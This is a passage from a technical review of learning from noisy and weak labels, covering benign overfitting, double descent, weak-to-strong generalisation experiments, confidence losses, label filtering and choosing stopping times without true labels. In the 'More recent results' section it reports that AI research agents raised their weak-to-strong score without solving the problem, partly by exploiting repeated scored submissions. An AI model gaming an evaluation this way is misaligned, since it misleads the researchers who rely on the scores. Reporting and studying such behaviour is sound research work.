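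When b is too small, the student learns too much noise through the shared part, and stopping early supplies the missing shrinkage. A student with too large a b already shrinks the rule too much, and stopping early would shrink it further. Its test error therefore falls until the end of training, but other kernels reach a lower error. Only b = b* lets the student both improve until the end and reach the lowest error available. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that no other kernel in the family they study can match that error at any stopping time.

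However, fitting every label can be only slightly better than stopping at a well-chosen point. In the first row, the stopped student comes within about a hundredth of a percentage point of the best kernel. The gap is larger when training starts from random weights. An explicit ridge penalty of b* − b closes the gap, so the student matches the best kernel's test error without fitting every label. The theorem shows that fitting every label can be optimal, but in this example doing so has no practical advantage over regularisation.

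The boundary depends on the noise but not on the number of labels. For a kernel with b = 1.89, training to the end is better if up to about 26% of the labels are random, and stopping early is better if more are. Just above the boundary, training to the end is only slightly worse than stopping early. On Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map for this kernel, the marked differences range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

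Simulations with a full nonlinear kernel matched the predicted curves. On the cat, dog and automobile photographs, some kernels got worse late in training and others did not, as the theory would suggest. But the theory keeps the kernel fixed, while deep networks learn their features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open why a deep network would reach roughly the right balance.

### Networks that did better when they stopped

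Earlier experiments on the same photographs suggested the opposite. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped. At every noise level, accuracy on held-out images rose and then dropped sharply during the 200 passes through the training data, and the drop was steeper with more noise.

They then fixed the noise at 20% and widened a 16-layer residual network up to fourfold. The best accuracy during training barely changed, but the final accuracy rose with width, so wider networks lost less accuracy by training to the end. Their theory gives a similar result for a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clusters. If the number of parameters is a fixed multiple of the number of examples and some labels are wrong, the error at the end of training stays above a positive constant,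 however many examples there are. This constant shrinks as the multiple grows. Stopping early brings the error towards zero.

Some of the wider networks also showed epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. According to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), Nakkiran and colleagues first reported this pattern in deep networks in 2019. In the 2022 paper's experiments, convolutional networks trained for 4,000 passes on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels showed the pattern only if they were wide enough to fit the labels.

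Nakkiran and colleagues explained double descent through "effective model complexity", roughly the number of examples that a training procedure can fit. They suggested that this number grows with training time, according to *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021). A long run would then pass through the same peak in test error as a series of ever larger models. They also found different degrees of double descent at different noise levels, as *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) notes.

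Double descent makes it risky to stop training at the first rise in test error, because the error may fall again. But it may not fall below its first minimum, so double descent alone isn't a reason to train until every label is fitted.

### Two theories of shallow networks

Two analyses from 2025 follow networks that learn their features, and both favour stopping. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study labels that depend on one direction in the inputs, plus random noise. Let m be the number of hidden units. Training then has three phases:

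- In the first, whose length does not depend on m, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
- In the second, training error falls slowly and test error stays roughly constant.
- In the third, which starts at a time proportional to m, the network fits the noise and test error rises. It ends at the error of a method with fixed features, so the network has "unlearned" the direction it found earlier.

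The delay occurs because the output weights must grow to an average size of order √m to fit noise, and this growth is slow under gradient flow. Wider networks therefore overfit later, which leaves more time to stop training. Montanari and Urbani derive these results with methods from statistical physics, after replacing the network's errors with Gaussian ones. The results agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks.

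Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network. Each input has a signal patch, which determines the correct label, and a patch of random noise. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal and gives the correct answer on every training example, including those with flipped labels. The loss is then at most ln 2 on each correct label and at least ln 2 on each flipped one, so the small-loss rule separates the two groups perfectly. In the second stage, the network uses the noise patches to fit a share of the flipped labels. If each class has a flip rate of 20%, the test error at the end of this stage is at least 10%.

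This bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each input contains the noise patch of some training example with fresh noise added. If that example had a flipped label, the patch can trigger the memorised answer. Han and colleagues include these patches to imitate misleading features that recur in real data, such as backgrounds. The proof gives no such bound for inputs with new noise patches, which would hardly resemble the memorised ones.

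They also trained a deeper network on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% of labels flipped. It fitted the flipped labels late in training, and its test accuracy was consistently lower than that of a network trained on clean labels. This comparison shows that label noise reduced accuracy, but it doesn't show that stopping early would have prevented the reduction.

### What could reconcile these results?

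The number of parameters per training example is part of the answer. Montanari and Urbani's main example has about three. The largest networks in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment have about 100, and some in their controls have more than 400. In the kernel theory, the result depends on how much of the fitting the student can do without changing its predictions on new inputs, and extra parameters may help with that. But the parameter count cannot explain everything. Wen and colleagues put the size of residual networks at around 10 million parameters, or about 200 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and their network still got much worse.

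Depth probably matters as well. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's two-layer network got worse late in training at sizes where deeper networks did not. Both 2025 theories concern two-layer networks.

The two studies differ in how much label noise they used and which classes they put it in. Wen and colleagues flipped up to 60% of labels across all ten classes they tested. When Boncoraglio and Zdeborová put random labels on cats and dogs, only about 10% of the labels were wrong. It was also in this setting that some deep networks still got worse under squared loss. Training their networks on cats and dogs with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped would make the comparison fairer.

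Training length may also contribute. A run of 200 passes could end before a second fall in test error that takes thousands of passes to appear, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's residual network had levelled off in runs of 400 passes or fewer. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the number of images and the learning-rate schedule, so we cannot yet tell which difference decides the outcome. For random errors, we can say only that a large, deep network may lose little by fitting them all.

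### Why this does not carry over to a teacher's mistakes

The random labels in these experiments follow no pattern. About half the automobiles are labelled "cat" and half "dog", so a network learns nothing general from them and has to fit each one separately. A student can learn a systematic mistake, such as labelling every small dog "cat", without memorising individual examples, so being large and deep would not stop it from repeating the mistake.

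The same thing happens in the kernel model. Suppose every label follows a linear rule whose weights point 36 degrees away from the true ones, so the teacher is wrong on 36/180 = 20% of inputs. According to the theory, with ε = 0, the best built-in penalty is 0.57 and training to the end minimises the student's disagreement with the teacher's rule. But as the number of labels grows, the student's error against the truth tends to 20%, the same as the teacher's.

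Fitting every label exactly can be especially worthwhile when the labels contain no random noise. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) identify regression problems in which exact interpolation recovers the underlying rule far better than an approximate fit does, with the largest advantage when there is no noise. If the teacher is consistently wrong, the student would recover the teacher's rule, including its errors.

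Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory also doesn't cover the case in which early stopping can remove a teacher's systematic mistakes. In that case, the true rule lies in directions where the inputs vary a lot, and the mistakes lie in directions where they vary little. Their boundary still holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, but only if the true rule has no special relation to those directions.

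## Do strong language models copy the mistakes of a weak teacher?

A large pretrained model trained on a small model's labels usually becomes more accurate than its teacher, but it repeats many of the teacher's mistakes. If it is much larger than the teacher, it often repeats more of them as training continues. How many it copies depends largely on how easily it can predict when the teacher will be wrong.

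### The founding experiment

In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, the teachers and students were models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's ceiling the student closes.

The team used three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which the team made from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

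| Task | Teacher labels | Passes over the data | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Soft | 2 | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Hard | 5 | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when student and teacher were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

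Students nearly always beat their teachers. But in chess, some students fine-tuned on a very weak teacher's labels did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

### Overfitting without repeated examples

In reward modelling, students much larger than their teacher often gained accuracy at first and then lost some of it. This happened well before the end of a single pass over the data, so the students had not seen any example twice. The loss was therefore not the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model does well on examples it has seen and worse on new ones.

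During the first pass through the training data, each example is new to the student. The student's loss on an example just before the update is therefore a fair estimate of how much it disagrees with the teacher on new inputs. This loss can keep falling while the student's accuracy on the true labels gets worse, because the student is learning to predict the teacher's mistakes on inputs the student has never seen.

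Suppose a pretrained student can already recognise refund requests. The first few hundred teacher labels show that the task is to identify them, and the student soon labels, say, 95% of emails correctly. But a fifth of the emails are thank-you messages that the teacher has marked as requests. As the student trains on more of these, it starts to mark such messages as requests too, and its accuracy falls towards the teacher's 80%. The clerk's random flips would not have this effect, because they follow no pattern that the student could apply to new emails.

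To measure the harm from overfitting to the teacher's labels, Burns and colleagues found the point in training at which each student was most accurate by the true labels. In reward modelling, stopping there typically added about 5 points of performance gap recovered (PGR). On the language datasets, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with using the teacher's labels on held-out examples to decide when to stop. When student and teacher were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training, so stopping early would have helped little.

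Choosing the stopping point this way requires true labels, which the student's trainers are assumed to lack. It also picks the highest point on a noisy curve, which slightly exaggerates the gain. Because the students on the language tasks went through the data twice, repeated examples may account for some of their loss in accuracy. Repetition is less of a concern in the reward modelling results, although the gain there is smaller.

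Reward-modelling students also did better when first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and adding early stopping based on true labels brought it to 30–40%. A student that already represents the task well may need to learn less from its teacher's labels.

### How many mistakes the student copies

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. On yes-or-no questions, it can be split into two parts. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, k the share of the teacher's correct answers that the student also gives, and c the share of the teacher's mistakes that it copies. Then

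student's accuracy = ak + (1 − a)(1 − c),

agreement = ak + (1 − a)c.

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − a)(2c − 1). Agreement is therefore higher than the student's accuracy exactly when the student copies more than half of the teacher's mistakes. For a teacher with 70% accuracy and a student that follows 95% of its correct answers:

| Share of mistakes copied | Student's accuracy | Agreement |
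|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.5% | 96.5% |
| 60% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| 0% | 96.5% | 66.5% |

Burns and colleagues found high agreement between student and teacher on all three tasks and at all model sizes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students were repeating some of the teacher's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, and these students trained without early stopping. The trend held when the team measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. The team suggests that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least with limited fine-tuning data. This agrees with the theory of Xue and colleagues, in which a student repeats only the part of the teacher's error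 that the student's own strong features can express.

Larger students also lost more accuracy late in training. But a larger student is more capable at the start, so it can lose more accuracy than a small one and still end up copying fewer mistakes.

A student can also learn more than its answers show. On some of the language datasets, the team fine-tuned models on teacher labels, then used true labels to train a linear classifier on the models' final-layer activity. The classifier was right 78% of the time on average. The same kind of classifier reached 72% on models without fine-tuning, and models fully fine-tuned on true labels reached 82%. So training on faulty labels made the correct answer easier to read from the model's internal activity, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the weakly taught students' own answers. The small transformers that Du and colleagues studied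 similarly computed a correct digit before overwriting it with a memorised one.

### Mistakes that are easy or hard to copy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues control where the wrong labels fall. In the simplest test, teacher and student are both linear classifiers that use a language model's internal features to answer science questions. The teacher sees only the first few features, while the student sees them all and can therefore reproduce the teacher exactly. They compared three kinds of label:

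- With the teacher's own labels, the student hardly improved on its teacher, and it agreed with the teacher far more often than the teacher was right.
- With true labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With random flips added to the labels of a 300-feature teacher, the student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips.

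In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as least squares does when it has enough data.

Whole language models were then fine-tuned on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved for a while and then began to copy its mistakes. When the wrong labels were those of the longest inputs, students learned the errors much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. When the errors were random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training.

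In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every input that gave the teacher's answer and asked the student for its own, so the student could copy the teacher just by reading it. Average PGR fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. The setting is artificial, but the result shows that the students' earlier success depended on their teacher being hard to imitate. A large student may learn to give its teacher's answers even when it has as much relevant knowledge as before.

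### A loss that permits disagreement

Ordinary training penalises a student for disagreeing with its teacher, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues reduce this pressure with an auxiliary confidence loss. Let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the teacher's soft label. Let h be the student's own current answer, written as 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If CE(f, y) is the cross-entropy of the prediction f against a target y, the student minimises

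(1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h).

This is the same as training on the target (1 − α)w + αh, where w is the teacher's label and h is the student's own answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the correct answer is yes, the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and the teacher gives it 0.2.

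| α | Training target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Pulls it towards "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Makes it less confident in "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | Makes it slightly less confident in "yes" |

With a threshold of 0.5, once α reaches 0.5 the target is never on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's own answer. A wrong label can then make the student less confident in a correct answer but no longer pulls it over to the wrong one. The student therefore learns what the task is mainly from the early labels and later relies more on its own predictions. The loss resembles the early-learning penalty of Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, and has the same weakness, because it also protects any mistake the student has already learned.

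The threshold varies between batches so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This matches the datasets, which have equal numbers of both answers, and should keep the student from drifting towards one answer for everything. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it helped a lot in a few cases.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement with the teacher, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the best cases, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which on these yes-or-no questions means the student copied fewer than half of the teacher's mistakes. The confidence loss also reduced late overfitting. When the gap between teacher and student was large, stopping by true labels rather than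 teacher labels raised PGR by 15 points without the confidence loss, but by only about 5 points with it.

The method relies on the student usually being right when it confidently disagrees with its teacher. It performed slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and it helped little or hurt performance when student and teacher were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. Confidence losses gave poor results when one answer was much more common than the other, and the balancing step is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. When the input included the teacher's answer, the loss raised average PGR only to 4.6%, with wide variation between tasks.

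### Ordinary regularisation did not help

Burns and colleagues also tried stronger weight decay and dropout to stop students from imitating their teachers, and found no significant improvement. Low-rank fine-tuning did not help at any rank they tried. Averaging the weights over the course of training did not help either, and neither did a loss designed for noisy labels. When they added random noise to the teacher's labels, students imitated the teacher less well early in training but were no more accurate in the end.

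These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned. The team also notes that its students were already bad at imitating their teachers, so regularisation may matter more for students that can fit the labels closely. Still, the results suggest caution in applying the linear theory directly to fine-tuning. In the linear theory, a ridge penalty helps if it shrinks the teacher's mistakes more than the truth, and a general penalty on a language model's weights may not do that.

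### Filtering out doubtful labels

Another approach is to try to remove the wrong labels before training the student. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do this for mathematics in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* They test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH. The teachers are chat models from the Llama 3 and DeepSeek families, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and the students are base models with 70 and 67 billion.

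The teacher writes ten step-by-step solutions to each question. The most common final answer becomes the label, and the share of solutions that reach it is the teacher's confidence. In the first stage, the student trains only on questions where this share is above a threshold. In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way, and its confident answers are added to the training set. Training then restarts from the original large model, using the combined set.

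The method includes a second stage because raising the filtering threshold made the labels more accurate but left easier and less varied questions. On MATH, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. When Shi and colleagues kept only the questions on which all ten Llama solutions agreed, the student scored 22.6% on MATH, compared with 27.2% without filtering. Its teacher scored 23.8%. Stricter filtering also leaves fewer questions, which may explain part of the student's lower score.

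An earlier chess experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the point about difficulty. Models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models that weren't fine-tuned, and sometimes slightly worse.

The table shows accuracy at the best threshold for each stage.

| Test | Teacher | All teacher labels | First stage | Second stage | True labels |
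|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

In the first row, PGR rises from 7% with all labels to 99% after the first stage and 121% after the second. A PGR above 100% means that the student did better than it did when trained on true labels.

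The first stage brings most of the gain. The second stage's benefit is less certain, because these figures are the best of many runs, chosen by test score. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the second stage improved on the corresponding first-stage student in all 16 combinations of thresholds. On MATH it did so in only 4 of 15, and its best result beat the best first-stage result by four questions out of 500. The second stage also needs its own filter. In one GSM8K comparison, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.5% with only confident answers added to the training set, but fell to 78.8% with all answers added.

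Shi and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the teacher's errors, but they measure only final accuracy and performance gap recovered (PGR). They do not report how often the student repeats its teacher's mistakes, or whether its accuracy rose and then fell during training. Less copying could explain the gains, but the students may also have learned from better solutions in other ways. A student trained only on final answers scored slightly below its teacher on GSM8K (13.6% against 14.6%).

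The method helped less on yes-or-no tasks. When a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model taught a 14-billion-parameter one, PGR on science questions rose from 50% to 61%. Gains at the best threshold were smaller for recognising paraphrases and judging ethical claims. Burns and colleagues had also found that keeping only a teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

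A confidence filter removes a mistake only if the teacher's confidence in it is low. A teacher that follows the refund rule would give the same wrong answer every time, so the label would pass any threshold.

### Tests on open models

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. The team trained the student with low-rank fine-tuning and used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement.

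The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference, a count this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference were not significant (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079), which suggests that the gains were small compared with the drops on the other datasets. The confidence loss also had little effect for models of roughly this size in the 2023 experiment, so this result doesn't contradict the large gains for bigger students.

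EleutherAI then tried to make the student rely more on what it had learned in pretraining. They had it relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They also fitted two classifiers to the pretrained student's internal activity, one using 50 nearest neighbours and the other linear with a ridge penalty. They tried using these classifiers to make predictions directly, to produce new labels, or to drop the 10% of labels that differed most from their predictions. None of these methods consistently improved the results, and no choice of penalty or number of neighbours was clearly better than the original settings.

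The team suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, the remaining gap to the ceiling would mostly come from knowledge that the student gains from true labels, and stopping the student from copying the teacher's mistakes could not close it.

A teacher can also know things that its student does not. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 12 pairs of teacher and student on 15 datasets, using a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

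similarity = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

If two models are right 70% and 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 81%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

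Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from their teachers on tasks where the two were less similar. This is a correlation, but it makes sense, because a student is unlikely to correct a mistake that it would have made itself. They also found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A more capable teacher makes fewer mistakes, but its student may be more likely to share them.

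### More recent results

Replications on more recent models are scarce, and it is hard to find any that track both accuracy and agreement through training, as the 2023 experiment did. The most informative is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same small Qwen1.5 model, in its chat version, to teach a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the best PGR was 23%. This task, reward modelling, had also been the hardest of the three in 2023, so the basic problem seems to have persisted with newer models.

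They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which reached a PGR of 97% after 800 combined hours. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal features, for instance because similar examples have the same label. This filter should remove mistakes that look random to the student but keep those that follow a pattern it can detect. Its success suggests that many of this teacher's mistakes looked random to the student. Another method, with a PGR of 68%, trains first on the teacher's most confident labels and then on all of them with smaller steps.

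These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were indirectly using the true labels. Some also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, such as guessing that the most common answer to a maths problem was correct. The best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and coding, but a second one failed on coding. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which is within the noise.

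Other recent methods also select which labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) predicts which questions the student can already answer, and for the rest it uses the teacher's labels, smoothed over similar questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its theoretical model, training on weak labels gives biased estimates of the truth, whether or not the labels are refined first.

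Fitting a faulty signal too quickly can also be a bad sign in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers instead of from labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested training with noisy rewards, very little data, or rewards derived from the model itself. Models that generalised went through a long phase in which training reward and performance on other tasks rose together, while those that quickly reached their maximum training reward had memorised instead of learning. Further pretraining on relevant text and training on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning enabled a small Llama model to generalise in all three settings, where it had previously failed.

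### Would a human teacher's mistakes be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why weak-to-strong training could work less well when the teachers are people instead of small models.

First, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Pretraining does not teach them to predict the answers of a particular small model. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for a student to copy than a small model's, which would make this case closer to the test in which the teacher's answer was written into the input. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes also may not hold for human labels, since a larger model is usually better at predicting people.

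The second is that the pretraining data may already have contained the answers. The science questions, for example, resemble material that is common online, so the student may only need the teacher's labels to learn which of its existing skills to use. Pretraining data would not show people demonstrating abilities beyond those of any person, so weak labels might not bring out such abilities as easily. The image experiment with the 56.6% accurate teacher is somewhat reassuring, because its students had seen no class labels in pretraining and still beat their teacher. But people can also classify images, and the teacher was still a model. To test the effect of human mistakes directly, the team proposed having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest available models.

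## How can one choose the penalty or the stopping time without true labels?

People usually choose a penalty or stopping time by comparing how well the resulting models score on labelled examples kept out of training (a validation set). If the teacher labelled these examples too, the scores measure agreement with the teacher, not accuracy.

Published results can hide the difficulty of choosing a stopping time without true labels. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), most studies report either the best test accuracy at any point in training or the average over the last few passes. Finding the best point requires true labels, so the benchmark also reports test accuracy at the point where accuracy on noisy validation labels was highest.

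### When noisy validation labels are enough

Suppose the clerk flips each validation label with probability r. For a student with true accuracy a, the earlier formula for random errors becomes

measured accuracy = r + (1 − 2r)a.

At a label noise rate of r = 0.2, students with true accuracies of 90% and 95% score 74% and 77% against the noisy labels. Both scores are too low, but their order is correct, as it would be for any r below one half. We therefore don't need to know r exactly to choose the better student.

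The formula requires that a label be equally likely to be wrong whether the student is right or wrong about that email. Random flips meet this condition if the student has not trained on the validation emails.

Comparing the two students also takes more noisy labels than true ones, because the noise has shrunk the gap in their measured accuracy from 5 points to 3. Suppose only the better student is right on 6% of emails, and only the other is right on 1%. The gap is then twice its standard error with about 110 true labels or about 310 noisy ones. In general, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2r)², which is 2.8 at r = 0.2 and 25 at r = 0.4.

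*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound for a single student. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is at least a 99% chance that the student's accuracy on fresh noisy labels is at most 4.8 points below its validation score. At r = 0.2, a 4.8-point gap corresponds to 8 points of true accuracy. Comparing two students on the same emails is more precise, because an unusually hard set of emails lowers both scores.

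With more than two classes, a similar formula holds if every wrong class is equally likely. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that this is the only kind of noise for which the student with the highest measured score is the best one, whatever the data and the candidates. Suppose half of all emails ask for a refund, and the clerk changes 40% of the correct "no" labels to "yes" but never changes a correct "yes" to "no".

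| Student | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 20% of the emails that do not ask for a refund | 90% | 78% |
| Wrong on 16% of the emails that do | 92% | 72% |

The less accurate student scores higher because its wrong "yes" answers often match flipped labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this kind of noise, a perfect classifier still gets the highest measured accuracy as long as the correct label is the most common one within each class. This is a weaker guarantee because it doesn't ensure that the more accurate of two imperfect students scores higher.

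Experiments have gone better than the theory suggests. Toner and Storkey trained image networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, stopping when validation accuracy had not improved for ten passes. In 93% of settings, stopping by noisy labels did at least as well as stopping by clean ones, or the ranges over three runs overlapped. The overlap criterion is loose, since 53.9% ± 27.9 counts as matching 75.1%, but most of the gaps were small. Toner and Storkey cannot fully explain why the method works so well for other kinds of noise. It failed for decision trees when 42% of labels were wrong. The depth with the best score on noisy labels was 18 points less accurate than the best depth.

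The waiting time also matters. On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, the ten-pass rule stopped training too soon. For all six loss functions, training to the end gave higher average accuracy than using either noisy or clean labels to decide when to stop.

### Why teacher labels favour imitation

Suppose the validation labels come from a teacher that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and makes systematic errors. Measured against these labels, an exact copy of the teacher scores 100% and a perfect predictor scores 70%. The formula fails because the copy's mistakes fall on exactly the inputs where the labels are wrong.

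Toner and Storkey's experiments also relied on the most likely noisy label being the correct one at every input. Once they raised the noise enough to break this condition, stopping by noisy labels immediately became worse than stopping by clean ones. A teacher that always gives the same answer to the same email violates the condition on every email it gets wrong, even if it is right on 95% of them.

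The table shows how this could mislead someone choosing when to stop a student of the 70% teacher.

| Point in training | Teacher's correct answers followed | Teacher's mistakes copied | Validation score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 30% | 72% | 84% |
| Middle | 96% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| End | 99% | 90% | 96% | 72% |

Validation on teacher labels can show when a student starts to fit random errors, but not when it learns systematic ones. A falling validation score probably means that the student is memorising individual labels at the expense of the teacher's general pattern. When the student learns systematic errors, however, the score keeps rising while true accuracy falls. This may be why Burns and colleagues recovered less of the performance gap when they used weak labels rather than true ones to decide when to stop training.

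The same problem affects the choice of penalty. In the ridge example with equal variances and unlimited labels, the student matches its teacher exactly at λ = 0. Validation on teacher labels would therefore select λ = 0, although λ = 1 halves the excess error.

In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the training data are stronger evidence for the teacher's rule than for the truth, so a student improves on its teacher only if it starts with a strong enough preference, or prior, for the truth. A penalty can act as such a prior. But more labels from the same teacher only add evidence for the teacher's rule, so we cannot use them to decide how strong the prior should be.

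### What the alternatives assume

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| True validation labels | A small set of correct answers | The set resembles the inputs the student will meet |
| A fixed training budget | Similar tasks with known answers | The best setting carries over to the new task |
| Noise-corrected validation | Noisy labels and their flip rates | Errors depend only on the true class |
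| Stability during training | The training set alone | Predictions become less stable when the student starts to fit wrong labels |
| Agreement between students | Unlabelled inputs | Each candidate's most common answer is right |

### A small set of true labels

If a student's true accuracy is 85%, its score on n true labels has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/n), which is 3.6 points with 100 labels and 1.1 points with 1,000. A hundred labels are usually enough to distinguish a student with 84% accuracy from one with 72%, but not to choose between neighbouring checkpoints.

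Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 10% of emails, and the better one is right on 60% of those, so their accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. When accuracy is measured on 100 randomly chosen emails with true labels, the worse checkpoint scores higher about 21% of the time, and the two tie another 10% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the worse one scores higher about 2% of the time.

True labels are more useful for the emails where the two checkpoints disagree, because the other emails cannot affect the comparison. In this example, 100 true labels for randomly chosen disagreements are about as informative as 1,000 for randomly chosen emails. Finding the disagreements requires only about a thousand unlabelled emails.

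The highest of many scores is partly due to luck, so it overstates the chosen student's accuracy. Measuring that accuracy fairly requires a separate set of true labels.

A larger problem is that people may be able to check only the easy cases. If the teacher is right on 98% of those, a student that copies the teacher exactly also scores 98%, and these checks provide little information about the hard cases. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model seems to have generalised well from weak labels, people need a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

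### Settings carried over from other tasks

One can also choose the penalty or number of training steps on tasks with known answers and use it unchanged on the new task. Burns and colleagues did something similar when developing their methods. They checked results against true labels many times but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks, which makes it less likely that a method works only on the tasks used to develop it.

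Using a fixed budget assumes that the speeds at which the student learns the truth and the teacher's mistakes are similar on both tasks. In the gradient-flow examples, stopping at t = 5 removed nearly all of the teacher's error in one case, but left the student with ten times the teacher's error when the directions of truth and mistake were reversed. If the best settings vary widely across the known tasks, their average is a poor guide to the best setting for the new task.

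### Correcting the score for noise

If we know how often each class's labels flip, we can adjust the validation score so that its average equals the true accuracy. In the example where the clerk turns 40% of "no" labels into "yes", we give each answer the following credit.

| Student's answer | Label "no" | Label "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1.67 | 0 |
| "Yes" | −0.67 | 1 |

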